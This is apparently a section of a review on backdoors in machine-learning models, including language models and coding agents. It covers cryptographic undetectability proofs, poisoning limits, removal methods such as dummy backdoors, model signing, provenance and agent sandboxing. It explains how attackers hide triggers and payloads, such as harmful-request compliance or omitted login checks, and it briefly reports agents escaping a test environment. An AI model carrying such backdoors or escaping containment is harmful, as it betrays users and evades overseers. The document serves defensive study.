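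In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two standard numerical libraries, which shows that an attacker needs no specialised cryptographic software. Their statistical tests of the weights and the answers found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. Such tests cannot rule out that some other efficient test would find one, and Collins and colleagues did not attempt to reproduce the argument from lattice problems.

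The backdoor also has serious weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to obtain *k*, which works on every other input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can efficiently create stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. Even if the backdoor is impossible to detect, it may therefore give the attacker little that others lack. The construction also covers only networks with one hidden layer of untrained features, whereas developers normally train every layer.

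Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The attacker draws the random weights so that they vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting this extra variation is the sparse PCA problem, and researchers have good evidence that it is hard when the variation is small enough.

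### Obfuscated models and backdoors that nobody else can trigger

An attacker might try to hide the signature check by making the whole model unreadable. A strong form of this is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs have the same length and give the same answer to every input, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart. But an obfuscated model would stand out among ordinary ones, and Goldwasser and colleagues noted that this guarantee alone would not make a backdoor white-box undetectable.

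*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by assuming that honest suppliers also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect their methods or private training data. The construction turns the network into a circuit of logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. If indistinguishability obfuscation and basic cryptography are secure, the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, however the original network was trained. Sentences have no last digits for an attacker to change, so the language-model version hides the trigger in the choice of words, assuming that the attacker has a suitable method of hiding messages in text.

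These constructions currently require too much computation to use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as inefficient and far from practical. Even an honest supplier would have to release a network containing an obfuscated circuit. Ordinary suppliers don't do this, so a user can avoid the attack by refusing any obfuscated model.

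Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) pursue a more limited goal in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. As summarised in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), their method compiles cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. No efficient defender can make the payload appear, even with white-box access, so trigger inversion fails, as does any test that waits for bad behaviour. A defender who noticed the compiled circuit could still reject the model without ever seeing the payload, so the backdoor is not fully undetectable under white-box access. The attacker must also write a special-purpose circuit into the weights, which cannot be done by poisoning data.

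### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot reliably find

All the guarantees so far would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve the underlying problem. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a statistical result, which limits even testers with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that training never changes. The matrix has *m* rows and *n* columns, with *m* much smaller than *n*, so it compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. Its entries follow the normal distribution.
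- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. Points that are close together stay fairly close, and points that are far apart stay fairly far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The attacker first chooses a secret list *z* of *n* numbers, each either 1 or −1. They then draw the random matrix *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. Adding *z* to an input hardly changes what the first layer passes on:

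*A(x + z)* = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

Suppose the matrix has one row, (0.9, −0.4, 1.2, 0.7), and *z* is (1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 0.9 − 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0, so adding *z* to an input doesn't change the result. The inputs (10, 20, 30, 40) and (11, 21, 29, 41) differ by *z*, and both produce 65. The later layers receive only this number, so their output is the same for both inputs.

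Anyone could find this *z* by trying 16 combinations. With 784 pixels there are 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, and if lattice problems are hard, no efficient search finds a change that works nearly as well. But a random matrix made without a backdoor almost always has such a *z* too, because there are so many candidates. The attacker adds nothing that such a matrix would lack, and knows *z* only because they chose it before the matrix.

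The two kinds of matrix still differ slightly. The attacker's method is more likely to produce matrices that have many suitable lists *z*. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks is at most about

√(*m*/*n*)

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If the matrix compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.1, and with a million inputs and 100 outputs it is 0.01. This bound does not depend on any unproved assumption. The cryptographic assumption is needed only to show that people without *z* cannot match the attacker.

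The bound is also close to the best possible for this method, because a simple test that adds up the squares of the matrix's entries almost reaches it. Forcing *Az* towards zero lowers the expected total from *mn* to about *mn* − *m*. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on small pictures of clothing, *m* is 256 and *n* is 784. The expected total therefore falls by about 256, or 0.4 standard deviations, and this test alone would be right about 58% of the time. The true distance is an open question, and the theorem guarantees little at this size because √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57.

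The researchers also measured how much knowing the secret helps. They planted backdoors in matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, then ran three algorithms to search for alternatives to *z*. The best alternatives left a first-layer difference roughly 190 to 390 million times larger than *z* did. The statistical theorem does not cover backdoors this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient testers might still be unable to detect them but have not proved it.

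The backdoor gives the attacker fairly limited power. It makes the network produce similar outputs for distant inputs, which could help someone plant a false match or avoid a true one, but it does not let the attacker choose a label, write text or issue commands. The second constraint also excludes most ordinary classifiers, because they compress many features into a few labels and so lose the distances between inputs. The network in the demonstration therefore produces only a numerical summary of each picture, and a separate classifier assigns the label. An honest developer could also use the method to prove ownership by revealing a *z* that nobody else could have found.

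### Pre-trained image classifiers

In May 2026, two teams tried to bring these ideas to the networks people actually use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with an image classifier that someone else has trained honestly. Its encoder turns a picture into a list of features, and one or more fully connected layers turn the features into a label. The attacker leaves the encoder alone and changes some columns of weights in the later layers:

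new column = old column + random noise + *ξ* × *s*

The secret direction *s* has only a few non-zero entries, and the random number *ξ* varies from column to column. The attacker designs a faint pattern that pushes a picture's features along *s*. The altered layers pass this signal on until it favours the attacker's label.

The proof compares this model with one that received only the noise. Telling them apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, so if sparse PCA is hard, every efficient tester's advantage over guessing approaches zero as the layers get wider. Choudhary and colleagues also show that, under further conditions, the noise almost never changes the classifier's answers. The model with only the noise therefore counts as clean, and an efficient detector that flags the backdoored model must flag clean ones nearly as often.

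Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce weights with this added noise. The choice of comparison matters in practice because someone who has the original classifier could see that its weights had changed and reject the file, even if they couldn't tell whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise.

Eggen and colleagues instead strengthen a direction that the network has already learned. A network that can distinguish deer from horses must represent some difference between them. The attacker amplifies that difference in a layer just before the output layer, then merges the two layers so that the finished network has the usual structure. The claim that this backdoor is undetectable is a conjecture, because a proof would need a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, and nobody has one.

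| | Choudhary and colleagues | Eggen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Hard to distinguish from the original plus noise, if sparse PCA is hard and the layers are wide enough | Nothing about detection in these networks |
| Tested on | Nine combinations of network and dataset | 16 pairs of classes, across two networks and four datasets |
| Average attack success | 60.8% to 99.6% | 85% to 100% |
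| Same trigger on the clean network | 0.3% to 28.6% | 0% to 96% |
| Largest loss of ordinary accuracy | 9.1 percentage points | 9 percentage points |
| Detection | Average advantage of 0.12 for three detectors | Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 |

The loss of accuracy weakens the first result. Noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the full backdoor lowered one network's accuracy by 9.1 points. A tester who knew the original accuracy could sometimes spot the backdoored version by running it on clean pictures, which is an efficient test. The proof concerns what happens as layers grow, so this doesn't contradict it, but the guarantee evidently doesn't hold for every network in the experiment.

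Some results were better than the average advantage of 0.12. On one combination, a detector called UNICORN flagged nine of ten backdoored networks and four of ten clean ones, an advantage of 0.5. With only ten networks of each kind, that result could partly be luck. Another detector, FeatureRE, was useless because it classified nearly all the networks in each combination the same way.

In the study by Eggen and colleagues, the clean networks' results matter most because they show how much the backdoor added. For one pair of blood-cell types, the trigger never fooled the clean network but fooled the backdoored one 89% of the time. For one pair of tissue types, the trigger worked on 96% of pictures with the clean network and 100% with the backdoored one. In cases like the second, the attacker could have used an ordinary adversarial example without changing the weights.

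### What poisoned labels cannot hide

The attackers in these constructions control the weights, the model's structure or the random numbers. Many real attackers could only supply training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot provide the same kind of secrecy, in which the attacker can use a trigger rule that no defender can work out, even after seeing many examples of triggers.

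Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 inputs as triggers or non-triggers and trains a model to produce the payload only for the triggers. The finished model is then a classifier for the trigger rule, since anyone can give it a new input and see whether the payload appears. In other words, the training has learned the rule from 10,000 labelled examples. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same training and expect an equally good classifier. Its error rate is

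missed triggers × Pr[trigger] + false alarms × Pr[no trigger]

If half of the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 5% of them and activates on 1% of the other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule is wrong on 3% of inputs.

Poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples, because successful poisoning would itself be such a method. A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the same argument applies.

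Kaneko's proof assumes that the trigger rule affects training only through the labels, so it does not cover attackers who optimise the training inputs against a secret key or write to the weights. It also assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs used to evaluate the backdoor, and that the defender can efficiently recognise the payload.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and each model was given 10,000 triggers. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under the other, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the accuracy on new lists, where guessing would score 50%.

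| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the training lists for the second rule, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, and the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning could not learn this rule.

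The results were similar for three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86% for the first, 79% for the second and 90% for the third, compared with 84%, 80% and 88% for the defender. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but their rules are not hard to learn from labelled examples.

The theorem is about reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, not discovering that the backdoor exists, since a defender with thousands of labelled triggers already knows that something is wrong. If the software firm had a large set of requests sorted by whether they set off the Marlowe Freight backdoor, it could probably spot the name without the theorem. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have examples of a subtle trigger and want a filter that catches new ones.

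Kaneko also tried to obtain examples without being told the rule, using a trigger-inversion program that was given the payload. The triggers required one to ten strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the program's examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. With ten, most attempts failed to reconstruct the rule accurately from 10,000 examples, so triggers can be hard to find even when the rule is easy to learn from them.

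### Backdoors that the attacker chooses directly

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors as a game between an attacker and a defender. As Kaneko summarises it, the attacker chooses a backdoored function directly from some class of functions, rather than having to train a model to learn it, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. A class is efficiently defendable if the defender can do this with a reasonable amount of computation.

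Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. A backdoored function agrees with the honest one on almost all ordinary inputs, so a defender could learn a substitute from those inputs and flag any input on which the model and the substitute disagree. This defense fails when the function is too complicated to learn. They also show that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, defenders cannot efficiently protect the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which includes practically any program.

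This negative result is consistent with Kaneko's theorem. An attacker who chooses the function directly can pick one that nobody could learn, but an attack through poisoned labels works only if a training algorithm learns the function.

### Which models the results cover

| Result | What the attacker controls | Models covered | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model, including its structure | Any classifier | No efficient black-box tester can detect it |
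| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers used in training | Certain networks with one hidden layer of untrained features | No efficient white-box tester can detect it |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The finished model | Networks whose honest versions are also obfuscated | No efficient white-box tester can detect it |
| Draguns and colleagues | The weights | Transformer language models with a compiled circuit | No efficient defender can trigger it, though they may detect it |
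| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | Any tester's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*) |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of a pre-trained model | Image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | Hard to distinguish from the original plus noise, for wide enough layers |
| Eggen and colleagues | The training and the last layers | Two common designs of image classifier | Undetectability is only a conjecture |
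| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned examples | Any model trained this way, including language models | A defender with enough labelled triggers can reconstruct the rule |
| Christiano and colleagues | The choice of backdoored function | Classes of functions | Learnable classes are defendable; general circuits are not, if obfuscation is possible |

None of the white-box undetectability proofs covers the downloadable language models and coding agents in ordinary use, because their developers train the early layers instead of leaving them random and don't obfuscate the weights. The proofs also don't cover image generators and speech recognisers trained in the usual way. Nobody has proved, for any of these systems, either that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection or that a defender can always find one.

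Hosted services are more exposed because their users have only black-box access. A dishonest provider could run the signature check in ordinary code beside a language model, and no customer could find the trigger by sending requests. But the attacker would have to get a signed input to the model each time they wanted to trigger the backdoor. The Marlowe Freight attacker could no longer rely on an honest programmer typing the company's name, and would need to plant a fresh signature in something the assistant reads, such as a project file.

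## What protection remains when detection fails?

A user who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still process the model in a way that would remove one, accept only files with a trustworthy history, or restrict what the model can do. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, but each works against only some attackers or payloads.

### Repairing answers without looking for a backdoor

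In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) introduce a mathematical way to remove backdoors without first detecting them, which they compare to washing hands without checking for germs. The method works on undetectable backdoors too and needs only black-box access to the suspect model. Two of the researchers had helped design the undetectable backdoors of 2022.

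One defense that does not depend on detecting a backdoor comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. The defender replaces the original question with random questions whose correct answers together determine the answer to the original. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer to the original question, but could not corrupt its answers to a large share of the random questions without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

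Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. The defender wants the answer for an input *x*\*, which may contain a trigger. They choose two random inputs on a line through *x*\*, at distances of 6 and 10 from it, and the model returns 32 and 40. The answer rises by 2 per unit of distance, so at *x*\* it should be 32 − 6 × 2 = 20. The model never receives *x*\*, so a trigger in it has no effect. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median, which a few corrupted answers can't change much.

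This procedure magnifies small errors. If the model's outputs had been 33 and 39, each wrong by 1, the estimate would have been 24, wrong by 4. The problem grows with the number of input features, *n*.

| The right answers are close to | What the defender does | Advantage over training a new model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Extends a line through two random points | Needs no labelled data | Errors can grow in proportion to *n* |
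| A polynomial of degree *d* | Fits a curve through *d* + 1 random points on a line | Needs no labelled data | Errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)ᵈ |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | Uses the model to find which patterns matter, then measures their weights on fresh data | Faster than known methods for some functions | Needs labelled data and a very accurate model |

With 100 features and a polynomial of degree 3, the factor in the second row is 900³, or about 730 million, so the supplied model would have to be extremely precise. Goldwasser and colleagues also give an improved method for linear functions. It reduces the growth in errors if the noise in the true answers is harmless, and it prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer for a chosen input up or down.

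The last row covers functions made up of a limited number of patterns, each with a substantial weight, such as shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. Any sufficiently accurate model of such a function must contain the same important patterns, whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender takes only the list of patterns from the suspect model and builds a new model from clean data, so the attacker's other choices don't carry over.

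The guarantees depend on the model's accuracy, which a defender can test on a random sample. The defender also has to know that the right answers follow one of these kinds of function, and the proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Nobody knows a comparable rule for computer programs or advice. The software firm could try something similar by replacing each customer's name with a random one and restoring the real name in the finished program. That would defeat the Marlowe Freight backdoor, but only because its trigger is a customer's name, and it would offer no proof of safety.

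### Retraining a suspect model

Practical removal methods change the model's weights and have no such proofs. Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, relies on some neurons in a backdoored network tending to respond mainly to the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, deletes the neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data to restore lost accuracy.

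Lazarus, a Microsoft attack, seems a natural target for fine-pruning because it overwrites dormant neurons. Zeng and colleagues agree that the neurons they edit are candidates for pruning, but caution that this does not show whether a particular pruning rule would remove the payload. Tanveer found that the small model Phi-2, altered with a different weight edit, still produced the exact payload after pruning at a 1% setting. An attacker can also place a backdoor in neurons that the model needs for ordinary tasks.

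*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, released in June 2026, takes the odd approach of adding a second backdoor. In the main experiments, the unknown backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The defender knew this but did not know the trigger, and proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a new trigger, the dummy, and fine-tune the model on 200 examples in which it complies with harmful requests containing the dummy. Include 200 examples of refusing harmful requests without it, so that the model doesn't become generally unsafe.
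2. Fine-tune the model again on 200 examples in which it refuses harmful requests even though they contain the dummy.

The second step also weakened the unknown backdoor, probably because the two backdoors shared part of their mechanism. The researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activity and compared the directions of the changes, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Pairs of triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Pairs of different types, such as a word and a writing style, mostly scored 0.6 to 0.8. Triggers that look different to a reader may therefore cause a similar internal switch from refusing to complying.

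The method worked on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In models that already had a backdoor when the defender received them, it cut attack success from 55–93% to 0–7%. The table compares several treatments of the Llama model. The last column gives the range of scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversational ability from 0 to 10.

| Treatment | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | MT-Bench |
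|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.04–5.30 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.32–5.44 |
| Pruning half of the adapter's weights | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.03–5.49 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.84–5.12 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.59–4.74 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.19–5.44 |

The pruning here removed the smallest weights, whereas fine-pruning removes inactive neurons. BEEAR, an earlier method, finds a change to the model's internal activations that makes the model comply, then trains it to refuse despite that change. BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor but left the model almost useless. Fine-tuning on refusals is the most informative comparison because it shows that teaching the model to refuse was not enough without the dummy trigger.

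The dummy method took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. Llama's scores for ordinary performance rose slightly and Qwen's changed little, but Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. Each result comes from a single run, with success measured on 99 harmful requests.

The defender needs to know the type of payload. When the dummy backdoor made a model insult the user but the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, attack success fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and it did not fall in Mistral. A defender could plant and remove several dummies for different payloads, but this would take longer and might harm the model more. The software firm would have to suspect missing login checks in particular, then train its assistant to omit them for a dummy customer, and then train it to stop omitting them.

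The researchers did not test the method against an adaptive attacker, who could try to build a backdoor that changes the model's internal activity in a different direction from any likely dummy. They also created their backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned data, so the method is untested on backdoors made by editing weights directly or poisoning pre-training data.

### What a signature proves

Provenance offers a different kind of protection, because a user who can rule out tampering doesn't have to repair the model. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a checksum computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. But a match shows only that the file is the one the hash was computed from, so an altered model will pass the check if the attacker also supplies the hash.

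A digital signature connects the hash to an identity. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signer computes the hash and signs that short code instead of the whole file. Models usually consist of several files, so the signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, uses a manifest that lists every file's hash.

Suppose the developer of the firm's coding assistant signs a release on Monday, and on Friday the firm downloads a copy and checks its signature with the developer's public key.

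| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| On Wednesday, a stranger edited a few neurons in the copy | Fails |
| On Wednesday, a stranger altered the chat template, but the developer had signed only the weights | Passes |
| On Sunday, an employee secretly replaced the weights with a backdoored version | Passes |
| On Thursday, a thief altered the model and signed it with the developer's stolen key | Passes |
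| The developer deliberately trained the backdoor into the model | Passes |

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the signer was honest or that the signer's systems were secure. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that its attack through unsigned templates would fail if the publisher signed the whole package and the user checked the signature when running the model. On open model hubs, publishers rarely sign the whole package because they treat templates and settings as files that anyone may adjust.

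Signing has become easier. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing tools in April 2025. NVIDIA now signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. But a signature protects only those who check it, and according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check when a server downloads a model still takes manual work. Red Hat ships a tool that can check models before they start on some systems.

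### Files that nobody can trace to the signed original

Even a careful user who runs a volunteer's quantised copy of a model may have no useful signature to check. The original developer's signature doesn't cover the copy, because quantisation changes the file. The volunteer can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer could sign a backdoored copy just as validly.

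A user could instead repeat the quantisation from the signed original and compare hashes. This already works well for ordinary software, where independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. For models, it requires the original weights, the exact settings, any calibration data and details of the quantisation software. Slight differences in how two machines do arithmetic can change the stored weights and therefore the hash.

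Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. The source material was available for 148, but none of the repositories recorded everything that Liu and Tsai's verification procedure required. All 198 lacked a full description of the build environment, for which the GGUF format has no field.

The difficulty of reproducing published model files looks fixable. Four repositories disclosed more than most, but not enough to reproduce any of their files in one popular 4-bit format. After supplying two missing details, researchers reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no effect on quality.

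An exact match between the user's quantised model and the volunteer's would rule out a backdoor that the volunteer added during quantisation. It would not reveal a backdoor already present in the original model, including the kind described earlier that stays inactive until someone rounds the weights. An honest volunteer and the user would both carry that backdoor into their quantised models.

### Records of origin and components

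A lineage record traces a model back to its base model and training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named a base model, and 7.1% named any training datasets. Publishers write these entries themselves, so a dishonest publisher can falsify them.

An AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of a system's components, covers more. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026) describes it as a record of the models and versions in a system, the datasets used for training and fine-tuning, and the software and infrastructure the system depends on. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners published voluntary guidance on these inventories in May 2026.

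Inventories are most useful once someone has discovered a backdoor. If researchers found one in a popular base model, a company with good records could quickly identify every product built on it. Without those records, the company might not know that an adapter it bought two years earlier came from the same source. However, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a public log of signatures shows who signed a file and an inventory lists its contents, but neither shows which site delivered it.

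### Official guidance

Government advice now includes most of these measures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published a guide to AI supply chain risks in October 2025 and revised it with other agencies in March 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) also issued it. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the guide's main recommendations are that organisations quarantine and test outside data before using it, check hashes and signatures, keep a registry of verified model versions, and require suppliers to provide an inventory of components. It also recommends including security requirements in contracts, such as a right to audit the supplier.

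The guide links its risks to NIST's attack taxonomy. NIST also publishes a broader framework for managing AI risks, which is voluntary.

Section 1512 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Department of Defense to develop and implement a security policy for its AI systems within 180 days. The policy has to cover model tampering and supply chain attacks (text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*). According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), section 1513 also requires the department to create a security framework for the AI it acquires and write it into its contracting rules. Suppliers would then have to follow the framework to do business with the department.

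Such rules should make it harder for a stranger or a careless supplier to introduce an altered model. They offer less protection against a supplier that meets every requirement but plants the backdoor itself, although audit rights would at least let a customer examine more than the finished file.

### Limiting what an agent can do

If a backdoored model escapes detection, the damage depends largely on what it can access. In their November 2026 paper on Lazarus, Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep passwords, sensitive files and production systems away from agents that don't need them. Users should also log an agent's commands, file changes and network connections. A person should approve consequential actions, such as running generated commands, changing files or sending data outside the organisation.

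Organisations have long limited the access of employees and programs in case one turns out to be untrustworthy, and the same can be done with an AI agent. Two related precautions are to run the agent in an isolated environment, separate from the user's machine, and to let it connect only to approved addresses.

Some security measures work regardless of a backdoor's trigger or how the attacker planted it. For example, an agent's payload might be a short command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. If the agent can't connect to the attacker's server, the download fails. If the program arrives by another route, isolation limits it to a temporary workspace that contains no passwords or customer records. A person who has to approve the command may notice the strange address, and a log lets investigators later find out what happened.

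Allowlists and human approval can still fail. An attacker may put the malicious program on a site that the company allows, and a person who approves hundreds of routine commands a day may stop reading them. The command from Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor would be especially easy to approve by mistake, because it ran when someone had asked the agent to set something up. Isolation can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into parts of Hugging Face in July 2026.

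Limits on a model's actions also don't help when the harm is in its answer. The Marlowe Freight assistant needs no passwords or internet connection to leave a login check out of a program it was asked to write. The firm itself then moves the flawed program out of the isolated environment and installs it at the customer's site. Likewise, a model takes no forbidden action when it recommends one supplier too often or mistranslates a military message.

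For these payloads, the user has to check the model's output. The software firm could have someone who did not use the assistant write a test that tries to open private pages without logging in, and require every program to pass it. This works because the firm knows what a correct program must do. Advice is harder to check because it may have no single correct answer. A user could compare recommendations from models made by unrelated suppliers, but the models might disagree for reasons other than a backdoor or share the same bias.

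### Matching protections to attackers

A dishonest provider is the hardest case to protect against. Signatures and lineage records rely on the provider's honesty, and a provider can design the backdoor to survive known removal methods. Kaneko proved that poisoned labels cannot install a certain kind of trigger rule, but a provider can write that kind into the weights. The user's main remaining protections are limits on the model's actions and independent checks of its work.

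| Attacker | Removal without detection | Provenance | Limits on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants data | Promising for poisoned fine-tuning if the defender guesses the payload; untested for pre-training | Reveals data that changed after someone recorded its hash, but not poison that was already there | Can block harmful commands, but not bad code or advice |
| Malicious fine-tuner | Promising if the defender guesses the payload; untested against an adaptive attacker | Shows who signed the model, but not whether it is safe | Same |
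| Redistributor | Seldom needed if the user can get the original | Strong if the signature covers every file and the user checks it | Same, as a second line of defence |
| Insider or intruder | Uncertain for direct weight edits | Strong for changes made after signing, unless the attacker has the key; no help with earlier ones | Same, unless the attacker can also change the limits |
| **Dishonest provider (hardest case)** | Proved only for simple kinds of function; the provider can prepare for practical methods | Identifies the provider, but cannot show that it is honest | Same, but a hosted service still receives everything the user sends |
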